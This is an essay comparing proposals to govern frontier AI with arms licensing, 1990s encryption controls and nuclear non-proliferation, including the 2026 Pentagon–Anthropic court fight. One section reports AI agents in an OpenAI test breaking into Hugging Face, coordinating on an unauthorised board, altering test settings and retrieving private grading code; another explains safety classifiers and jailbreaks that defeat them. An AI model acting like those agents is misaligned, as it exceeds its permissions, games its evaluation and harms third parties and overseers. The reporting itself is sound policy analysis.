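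The second premise holds for some uses. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) lists weapons development, foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations among the uses the company permits. Media reports that Anthropic filed in court link Claude to the American operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. Gupta calls the American war with Iran, which began the next month, the first in which an army used frontier AI on such a scale. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put frontier AI on its classified networks.

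The third premise is much weaker. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and it gave Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements of the same size. Together they are worth at most $400 million a year, about 1% of the $37 billion that businesses spent on generative AI in 2025. Governments buy nearly all the world's fighter jets, so a fighter maker loses few customers to a licence requirement, whereas an AI company would need permission to serve customers such as banks and software firms.

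Arms law already ranks allies. Congress gets less time to object to sales to NATO members, and since 2024 much of the arms trade with Britain and Australia has needed no licence. The AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 tried to do something similar by sorting countries into three tiers. But ranking allies is easier for arms, because few countries need stealth fighters and those that miss out can often buy another jet. When the Diffusion Rule put Switzerland and India in the second tier, it affected their universities and hospitals as well as their armies.

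### What arms rules would mean for buyers, the public and suppliers

Foreign buyers would need their own government's help. A hospital group in Jakarta, for example, could not simply open an account, and the Indonesian government might have to promise that nobody would share it. Inspections would be easier than for missiles because a provider of hosted access can see every request, though many buyers would dislike the provider seeing them. Gupta adds that the provider's home government could weaken a foreign army's AI without openly cutting it off, for example by slowing its responses or substituting an older model. She wants contracts that forbid withdrawal during a conflict and require providers to disclose material changes. Arms exporters seldom give up such powers, because the threat of withdrawal is one of the reasons they sell.

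The public at home could keep using the models only if providers checked users' identities. Foreign students and workers without permanent residence would need approval. American companies would also need permission to release frontier open-weight models if regulators treated model weights like gun designs. In 2013 the State Department made an American group take down its design files for a plastic pistol that anyone with a 3D printer could make, after people had downloaded them more than 100,000 times in two days.

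Approving foreign users case by case would give AI suppliers a larger caseload than arms officials have ever handled. The State Department decides tens of thousands of arms licences a year, and a popular AI service can gain that many foreign users in a day. Case-by-case approval is workable only for a model with few customers, such as Anthropic's Mythos, which had a few dozen partners in April 2026.

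The history of satellites suggests that arms licensing can also push buyers toward foreign suppliers. In 1999 Congress put commercial satellites on the munitions list, after accusations that American companies had helped China improve its rockets. A European manufacturer then advertised satellites free of listed American parts, which its customers could launch on Chinese rockets without US approval. American manufacturers lost market share, although economists dispute how much of the loss the rule caused, and in 2014 the government returned licensing of most commercial satellites to the Commerce Department.

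### Encryption as a munition

Software has been regulated as a defence good before. Until the 1970s, encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can read them, was mainly of interest to armies, spies and diplomats. The US government put it on the munitions list with tanks and missiles, and it was still there when home computers and the internet created a mass market for it.

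Companies could generally export only weak encryption, with 40-bit keys. A key is a secret number, and an eavesdropper who lacks it can try every possibility. Forty bits allow 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible keys. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours using about 250 idle computers. Each extra bit doubles the work, so at that pace a 56-bit key would have taken 26 years. Eighteen months later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

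Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released a free program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in June 1991. It gave ordinary people strong encryption for their email. Users copied it over the internet, and it soon spread abroad. Federal investigators spent three years considering whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a munition, and prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

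PGP's supporters took advantage of export rules that were more lenient on printed code than on code on disk. The State Department had already let the engineer Phil Karn export a textbook containing encryption code but refused him a licence for a floppy disk with the same code. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995, and European volunteers later scanned a printed copy of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it.

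Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley graduate student, challenged the rules in court after the State Department told him he would have to register as an arms dealer and get a licence before publishing an encryption program he had written. In 1996 a federal judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, ruled that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution, and later that the licensing system unlawfully restrained it. In May 1999 two of three appeal judges agreed, reasoning that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another and that officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a licence. They did not decide whether the same protection covered code that only machines read. The full appeals court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. The appeal ruling therefore never became binding precedent, though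 people often cite it as if it had.

President Bill Clinton had begun to relax export controls in November 1996 by moving commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department. Companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover keys. Few customers wanted encryption whose keys the American government could recover. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. In January 2000 the government let companies sell encryption of any strength to most of the world after a single technical review, and let programmers publish source code if they notified officials.

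Although strong encryption existed, the export controls meant that for most of the 1990s foreigners who installed an American web browser usually got the weak kind, and many of them probably never noticed. American intelligence agencies gained several years of easier eavesdropping. People who conclude that the controls were futile understate this effect. For example, a sponsored post on the website of ISACA, an association of IT auditors, argues that a government cannot control the export of mathematics when researchers publish it and competitors can rebuild it. The controls later put Americans at risk too. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick modern browsers and websites into using the old export-grade keys, which some software still supported.

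Stan reports that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, cited the limits on encryption when he argued that export controls can keep AI companies in line. Those limits are a good precedent for the government's power to classify software as a weapon, but a poor one for keeping that classification in place once companies want to sell the software worldwide.

### What carries over from encryption to AI

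The clearest similarity between encryption software and AI models is that both can be copied. Once PGP was online, no prosecutor could retrieve it, and the same is true of an open-weight model. Both also have foreign substitutes. There were 805 foreign encryption products in 1999, and Airbnb and DoorDash already run Chinese AI models. Commercial demand for AI has grown faster than it did for encryption, which became indispensable to business only when people began to shop and bank online.

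The controls on encryption also weakened defences, and controls on frontier AI may do the same. A foreign hospital that cannot use a model like Mythos may leave flaws in its software that a criminal later finds, and American hospitals run some of the same software.

It is doubtful that model weights count as speech in the way encryption source code did. The appeal judges protected source code because people read and write it to communicate. People do not read two trillion weights to learn an idea, so weights resemble machine-readable code, on which the judges gave no view. A company's published description of its training methods would have a better claim to protection.

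The case for controlling an AI model that finds and exploits security flaws is stronger than the case for controlling encryption, which is mainly defensive. The government worried that encryption would hide criminals' messages, but such a model can be used to break into a bank.

Encryption also needs very little compute, and a 1991 home computer could run PGP. The weights of a two-trillion-parameter model take up about 2 terabytes, and an H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a user needs at least 25 chips just to hold the model. Smaller models run on much less, but a person who wants the best one usually has to rent it from a provider. According to the ISACA post, this is the main change since the 1990s, because a provider can now withdraw access altogether. The post adds that providers rarely know their users' citizenship, so a ban on foreign nationals can force them to shut a model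 down for everyone.

Finally, good encryption remains secure for a long time, so a person who got a copy of PGP with a long key in 1995 had little need for a better one. But AI users keep wanting the next model, so a government that controls access to the newest ones always has something to withhold. The encryption case is therefore strong evidence against controls on published weights, but little evidence about hosted access to the newest models, which had no equivalent in the 1990s.

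### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Arms law also governs the relationship between a government and its own suppliers. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over whether a company may limit how its own country's armed forces use its product.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the Defense Department's use of Claude. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used a special version of Claude since March 2025 under a contract that prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Officials did not treat these limits as a danger at first, and they cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting.

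In the autumn of 2025 the department insisted on a new contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to choose human targets by itself. The company also held that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept.

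Hegseth threatened either to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk or to invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Froman, in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad*, describes the supply-chain label as reserved for American adversaries and never before applied to an American company. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, lets the president compel companies to fill orders necessary for national defence. The threats conflicted, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous for the armed forces to use and the second that it was essential to them.

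Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also barred anyone who did business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. Gupta notes that OpenAI stepped in within hours.

### Two courts and two laws

The Pentagon had designated the company under two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

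| | Case in California | Case in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement statute first passed in 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| The risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may "manipulate" a product so as to disrupt how it works |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
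| Next step | The government was expected to appeal | Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, in breach of the First Amendment. She relied heavily on the government's conduct. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, and in April officials were discussing how to use Mythos. The government first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude down during a war, but by the summer it had stopped relying on that claim, because the evidence showed that the company could not reach a model once the military had installed it. It argued instead that a future version might contain sabotage, a risk Lin thought equally possible with other software suppliers.

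The order struck down the designation, the government-wide ban and the boycott, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

The appeals court in Washington had already refused in April to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military supplies in wartime. In September Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, upheld the designation. He reasoned that Anthropic's deliberate training of Claude to refuse some tasks counts as manipulation under the 2018 law, whatever the motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic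 A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as having "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions" and reports that the ruling does not bar Anthropic's products from the rest of the federal government.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports her view that Congress was worried about threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not about an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Her objection is persuasive because almost every AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the Pentagon could designate any of them on the majority's reading. The majority can reply that officials must still show a risk to national security, and it found that Claude had refused tasks that government users requested. Lin's order describes one such refusal at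 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version.

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast.

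The two sides still disagree publicly about what the limits were. On television on 20 November, Michael said that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Lin's order lists only two remaining restrictions, and neither bans weapons development.

### Whether an arms maker may set terms of use

Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, frames the government's case as the question of whether a state is truly sovereign if a private company can limit its use of a decisive military technology. A missile maker, by comparison, does not choose targets. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor of mission-critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. The best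 evidence for this worry is Michael's account of a meeting in December 2025. He said that Anthropic's leaders offered exceptions to their limits, but that the military would have to call the company in real time to get one, which no commander would want to do during an attack.

Terms of use are common in the arms trade. The United States restricts what foreign governments do with American weapons, and France decides which missiles India may fit to its Rafale jets. But governments rather than companies impose these terms, and voters can remove a government. Froman also acknowledges the opposite danger, asking whether the people remain sovereign if their government can use AI models without limits.

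Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance differ in kind. The first is largely a maker's judgement about reliability, like the speed in an aircraft manual above which the wings may fail. Manufacturers routinely set such limits, and an air force that ignores them does so at its own risk. The limit on surveillance is about purpose. Claude may be quite capable of sorting through millions of Americans' records, but Anthropic objects to the result. Elected legislators have a better claim than a company to make that decision, although they had not updated the law.

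Anthropic's strongest precedent is a supplier's refusal to sell. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage after its employees protested, and the Pentagon turned to other suppliers. Both courts accept that the military may likewise replace Anthropic. A refusal gives the supplier a veto only if no other supplier is good enough, and OpenAI's quick arrival suggests that the military had an adequate alternative in February. So a supplier may reasonably state its limits before it signs, and the state may reasonably buy elsewhere. Nothing in ordinary arms purchasing supports Hegseth's attempt to stop the military's other suppliers from dealing with Anthropic at all, and the government conceded in court that no law authorised it.

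A developer can build its terms into a model, because training shapes what the model will do after delivery. This is the majority's best point, and foreign buyers have more reason to worry about it than the Pentagon does. If a model refuses an Indian ministry's request during a crisis, the ministry cannot summon Anthropic's chief executive to a meeting, and Gupta notes that it lacks the standing in American courts on which Anthropic relied.

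### Agents that act unasked

All these rules assume that somebody decides to use the weapon. Officials vet the buyer, the buyer promises to use the weapon properly, and inspectors check that it is still where it should be. Even a landmine, which explodes without an operator, does what its maker designed it to do where a soldier buried it.

In July 2026, AI agents taking an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI also disclosed that five agents had run commands on its research computers, changed the test's settings and retrieved private grading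 code. The company called the break-in a "warning shot". California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable.

An arms licence would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because there was no foreign buyer to vet and no promise to break. The only user was OpenAI, which was testing its own product and had not asked the agents to carry out the attack.

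## Nuclear material: the case for non-proliferation rules

Nuclear rules apply to the material and the sites that handle it, whereas arms licensing applies when there is a buyer. International inspectors visit a power station whether or not it exports anything. Some scholars and governments want similar checks on the companies and data centres that train frontier models.

### How the nuclear regime works

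A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Non-proliferation rules concentrate on this material because making it is harder than designing a crude bomb. In an American experiment in the 1960s, a few young physicists without access to classified information worked out a credible design. The material is usually plutonium or uranium rich in one form of the element, uranium-235. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235. Enrichment plants raise that to 3–5% for most power stations, and the same kind of plant can raise it to about 90% for weapons.

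The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, sends inspectors to nuclear sites, and much of their work is bookkeeping. The uranium-235 that enters an enrichment plant has to leave in the fuel or the waste, or still be there. If a plant received 65 kg of it and inspectors can account for only 40 kg, somebody has to explain the missing 25 kg, which is roughly what the agency counts as enough for one bomb once it is highly enriched. Inspectors also weigh containers, take samples, seal stores and leave cameras running between visits.

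Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT), the five countries that had already tested a bomb (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) kept their weapons and promised to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members agreed not to have nuclear weapons and accepted inspections. In return they received a recognised right to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that countries with the technology would share it. Members may not export nuclear material to a state without nuclear weapons unless IAEA safeguards cover it.

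Nearly every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. In the 1980s Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency were checking the sites it had declared. The agency later sought wider powers to look for undeclared sites.

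### Why arms sales are a different model

Arms exporters rank buyers by how much they trust them. By contrast, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) bars the five nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons to anyone, including their closest allies, and a country qualifies for civilian nuclear technology by accepting inspection, whatever its alliances. The inspectors work for an international agency, whereas arms sellers send their own inspectors.

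People often confuse the two models when discussing AI. When Amodei likened chip sales to arming North Korea, he was comparing chips with finished weapons, which no treaty member may sell. Scholars who propose non-proliferation rules for AI compare chips with enriched uranium, which power companies in dozens of countries buy under inspection. Their comparison implies that chips should be sold under conditions rather than banned. Copying the treaty literally would also make China one of the five privileged states.

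### Chips in place of enriched uranium

The argument for AI runs as follows:

1. Nobody can build a bomb without fissile material, which is scarce, detectable and made by few suppliers.
2. Governments can therefore allow nuclear power and still check that nobody diverts the material to weapons.
3. Nobody can train a frontier model without thousands of advanced chips, which are also scarce, detectable in such numbers and made by few firms.
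4. So governments can allow peaceful uses of AI and still check that nobody trains a dangerous model in secret.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives numbers for the third premise. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, made up of exporting governments, controls a list of dual-use goods that each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three. The counts suggest that chip supply is more concentrated, although they compare ordinary nuclear equipment with the steps in chipmaking that have the fewest suppliers. A customer can also rent access to a chip in another country, which is impossible with the uranium in a bomb.

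Chips are in one respect a better point of control than uranium, which keeps for millions of years. Chips go out of date within a few years, so a country that loses its supply soon falls behind.

### Belfield's four institutions

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, wants governments to begin with domestic regulation. A company would notify its government before any training run above about 10²⁶ operations. Later it would have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually it might need permission. It would also report on its security, open its data centres to auditors and share test results before release. If a company refused, governments could stop it from accumulating chips.

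An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would turn national rules into common standards, check that members followed them and help spread AI's benefits. Belfield would leave inspections of data centres until last. The IAEA did not settle its own model inspection agreement until the early 1970s. Companies also resist visits that might expose their secrets, as American drug makers did in the 1990s when they lobbied against inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons.

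Belfield's counterpart to the NPT is a Secure Chips Agreement, which would give countries a reason to cooperate. Members would refuse to export large quantities of the best chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. They would track chips in a registry, which could start with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Later they could require chips that verify their own location or cannot be connected into large clusters.

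Finally, the United States, its allies and leading companies would carry out the largest training runs together. Belfield prefers to model this project on the F-35, whose partner countries received technology, contracts and aircraft according to what they paid. Many people instead propose a "CERN for AI", after the European particle-physics laboratory, but he thinks AI has too many military uses for rivals to share a laboratory. He ranks the allied project above private companies and a purely national project on legitimacy and safety, but last on feasibility.

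Belfield expects the agency to begin without China, because of Chinese anger over the chip controls and Western fears of espionage. This is a serious departure from the nuclear model, because the Soviet Union belonged to the IAEA from the start and both sides of the Cold War had a say in its rules. An agency made up of American allies would mostly inspect countries that already trust one another.

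### Keeping dangerous models from terrorists

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium, but mainly to keep them from terrorists and small pariah states. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect the great powers to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any project that might let one of them dominate. They propose non-proliferation rules for terrorists and pariah states because such threats may not deter them.

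Under the plan, a seller would need a licence naming the chips and the recipient, and owners would report every resale. Tamper-evident cameras would show that the chips were still in place, and officials would verify the disposal of old ones. Unlike uranium, a chip could also estimate its own position from the time signals take to reach known landmarks, and shut down if it had left the permitted country.

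Under the plan, companies would also guard their weights against criminals and disloyal staff. They would not try to make them safe from a superpower, because that would mean removing the many Chinese nationals who work at American AI companies, and Hendrycks and colleagues think the loss of talent would do more harm. Developers would check customers' identities, so that a virologist could get help with dangerous pathogens but an anonymous user could not. Governments would test these safeguards. The plan avoids licensing developers, because best practice changes too quickly, and would instead make them partly liable for disasters their models help to cause.

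Hendrycks and colleagues argue that compute is to AI what uranium is to nuclear weapons. As evidence, they cite a correlation of over 95% between the compute used to train models and their scores on standard tests. This correlation probably overstates the role of compute, because models trained with more compute are usually also newer and built with better methods.

### Three objections and the replies

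Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody else can get. They reject the comparison with AI on three grounds.

They argue that AI is much more widely useful than nuclear technology, which supplies less than 10% of the world's energy and matters politically mainly because of the bomb. Belfield replies that his rules would affect only a few companies and fewer than one in 400,000 chips. That is a good answer about training, but the same chips also run finished models for customers. Uranium has a natural dividing line, since fuel enriched to 4% cannot explode like a bomb, whereas a chip that can serve a hospital can also help to train a dangerous model. Chips that cannot join large clusters would come closest to low-enriched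 fuel, because they could run many finished models but would be poor for training a frontier one.

Horowitz and Kahn also point out that AI's strategic value grows gradually. A country's first atomic bomb, even an old design, transforms its position, while a better model gives an advantage more like that of a better engine. They accept that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, might give its creator a lasting lead, but they call the idea unproven. One reply is that a particular ability can still matter as soon as a model has it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. The argument from gradual gains is strong against limits on general capability, where any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but weaker against limits on specific abilities. Officials can enforce limits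 on specific abilities only by testing models, because counting chips does not show what a model can do.

The remaining objection is that AI has no true counterpart to fissile material. Chips come closest, but smugglers have moved many of them to China, and Horowitz and Kahn expect Chinese firms eventually to make their own. Belfield replies that although a trained model may be intangible, training it takes physical resources. Extrapolating from 2024 trends, he calculated that a leading training run in 2030 could need tens of millions of H100-class chips and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people. Smugglers carrying chips in luggage could not supply a site that large, and satellites could find it.

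Satellite images could not show, however, whether the chips were training a model or serving customers. Belfield therefore suggests that auditors send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with an undeclared training run would reply late, and the auditor would learn nothing about the content of its work.

### Better methods on the same compute

Belfield concedes that his proposals would be much less attractive if developers found significantly better algorithms, because they could then train equally capable models with fewer chips. Estimates of how fast algorithms are improving differ widely. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. According to the underlying paper (2025), the rate may depend on the size of the training run. Repeating the analysis on two families of Meta's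 LLaMA models gave estimates between fourfold and eightfold, with margins of error as wide as one to ten.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Californian research institute MIRI, estimates algorithmic progress at 16 to 60 times per year for matching a capability that another model has already reached. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that the result depends on models such as Grok 3, whose developers used enormous compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model looks efficient by comparison.

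With the compute needed for a given capability falling sixfold a year, a fixed threshold such as Belfield's would soon miss capable models, as the one in the AI Diffusion Rule would have done. If the material needed for a bomb fell at the same rate, the 25 kg of uranium-235 would shrink to about 4 kg after one year and less than 120 grams after three, so inspectors looking for missing kilograms would soon fail to notice the loss of enough material for a bomb.

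The best reply is that better methods don't make large training runs unnecessary, because the leading companies use the same methods on larger clusters. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) also suggests that small developers gain less from better methods. It estimates that a decade of new methods made training about 3,360 times more efficient at the scale of 2023 training budgets, but perhaps only 20 times more efficient at a very small scale. The larger figure is extrapolated from measured trends. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model better methods as partly a product of spending on compute. If they are right, a country short of chips would also discover new methods more slowly, but their model assumes this link rather than testing it.

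Whether chips can stand in for uranium therefore depends on the danger governments have in mind. If they want to know who is training the most capable models, counting chips is still useful, because large clusters give their owners an advantage. If they fear a fixed ability, such as designing a pathogen, chips are a poor substitute for uranium, because the compute needed for that ability falls every year until a small group can afford it. This problem is worse for *Superintelligence Strategy* than for Belfield, because its non-proliferation rules are aimed at terrorists. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that non-proliferation is not a permanent solution, and would use the time it gains to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment.

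### Models already released

Inspectors can search for missing uranium because the total is fixed, but model weights can be copied, so deleting every copy but one achieves very little. Hendrycks and colleagues say a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction would be "irreversibly proliferated" once its developer published the weights. They focus on preventing publication, and Belfield likewise wants regulators to test models before release. Neither plan includes a way to recover models that are already public.

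Once a model is published, officials can inspect only the chips that run it. Belfield's auditors would learn whether a chip was busy but not which model it was running, and many smaller models run on ordinary computers. Someone with a published bomb design still needs uranium, whereas a small firm can rent enough chips to run even a very large published model.

The NPT let five known governments keep their nuclear weapons, but nobody can list everyone who holds a copy of an open-weight model. A treaty on AI could therefore cover only models released after a certain date. It would also need China's support, since Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models. Hendrycks and colleagues think China has its own reasons to cooperate. They point out that the United States worked with Russia to secure nuclear material after the Soviet Union collapsed, because neither side wanted terrorists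 to get it. China's draft export rules of October 2026 would automatically grant licences to open-source projects, which suggests that China does not yet see open-weight models as a similar danger.

### Peaceful use in exchange for inspection

An AI version of the nuclear bargain would let a country buy advanced chips, and perhaps use the best hosted models, if it allowed inspectors to check its large data centres. Belfield argues that this would treat China better than the present chip controls do, because it would offer a way to regain access. He expects importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to resent the conditions, and critics to repeat an old complaint about the NPT, that it allows some countries to have a dangerous technology and forbids it to the rest.

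Civilian nuclear technology can also bring a country close to having weapons. Japan has the plutonium and the industry to build a bomb fairly quickly, although it has chosen not to. Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026), in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe’s AI Strategy*, recommend that Europe take a similar position in AI, keeping enough engineers, computers and open-weight models to produce a good-enough system of its own if it lost access to the best ones.

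Altman and OpenAI colleagues called for an IAEA-like body in 2023, and Belfield lists the Pope and the UN secretary-general among the idea's other early supporters. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has also cited the IAEA as an example. In September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, proposed an international body to oversee AI, which Støre compared to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

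Leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission then signed a joint statement calling for mandatory testing before release, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The statement also asks UN members to consider a body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene governments when AI crosses agreed thresholds. The signatories include the Netherlands, home of ASML, but not the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India.

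At the UN Security Council the next day, Amodei asked for common testing standards and stronger verification, while the United States opposed a global regulator, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). President Trump had already rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI. The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that Washington and Beijing had discussed notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Robert Trager, a governance researcher at Oxford, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in December that there was little hope for now of a binding treaty on the pace of AI. He proposes a standards organisation modelled on those for global finance. Horowitz and Kahn also prefer standards bodies, such as the one for civil aviation.

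Amodei has proposed inspecting the developers as well. In September, Amodei (2026) called on companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to slow the growth of AI's capabilities. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, each leading company would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to check its training methods as well as its finished models. These evaluators could recognise a dangerous model however little compute it had used, which counting chips cannot do.

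They would also learn the methods themselves. Anthropic let METR examine its internal data in 2026, and METR concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But Anthropic removed much of the detail before publication. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. The IAEA has a similar problem at enrichment plants, where its inspectors must check the uranium without spreading knowledge of how to build the centrifuges.

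## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models and the licensing that followed

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to restrict access to an AI model for the first time. The Commerce Department acted alone, through a private letter to Anthropic, ten days after President Trump signed an executive order that disclaimed any licensing of new models. No international inspectors were checking AI developers at the time.

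### Staged release before the order

AI companies limited access to their own models long before the government did. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages because it worried about disinformation. RUSI sees the restricted release of Mythos in April 2026 as a continuation of that practice. Anthropic gave the first version, Mythos Preview, to selected defenders through Project Glasswing and widened the group on 2 June. OpenAI offered security researchers and companies similar access through GPT-5.5 Trusted Access for Cyber and GPT-5.5 Cyber. Some security researchers say they don't understand what kind of access they have or how freely they may probe the models.

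On 9 June Anthropic released its next model in two versions, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to Glasswing partners.

Fable's main safeguard is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block dangerous requests for help with hacking. Anthropic set them to refuse some harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous. A jailbreak, or method of getting past safeguards, can be narrow, unlocking one behaviour, or universal, unlocking a whole class of them. Anthropic warned at launch that probably no model can resist every jailbreak. Selling the same model in two versions therefore works only as long as the classifiers hold, because anyone who defeats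 them completely effectively has Mythos.

### Executive Order 14409

In his June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump told the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model was covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner. The developer and the government would then choose those partners together.

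The tests assess only cyber abilities, so a model that was very good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not be covered. The order also includes a small element of universal service, directing officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

The administration had nearly issued the order in May but withdrew it over fears that it would block innovation, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). The final version cut the government's preview period from 90 days to 30. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likens the approach to the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which governments coordinate export controls on dual-use goods such as sensors and lasers. However, Wassenaar controls involve licences, whereas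 a developer could decline to take part in Trump's framework.

The disclaimer of licensing states only that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit. Another clause preserves all existing legal powers of agencies, including the Commerce Department's export controls.

### The letter of 12 June

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, three days after the launch. Until further notice, the company needed a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, unless they were permanent residents.

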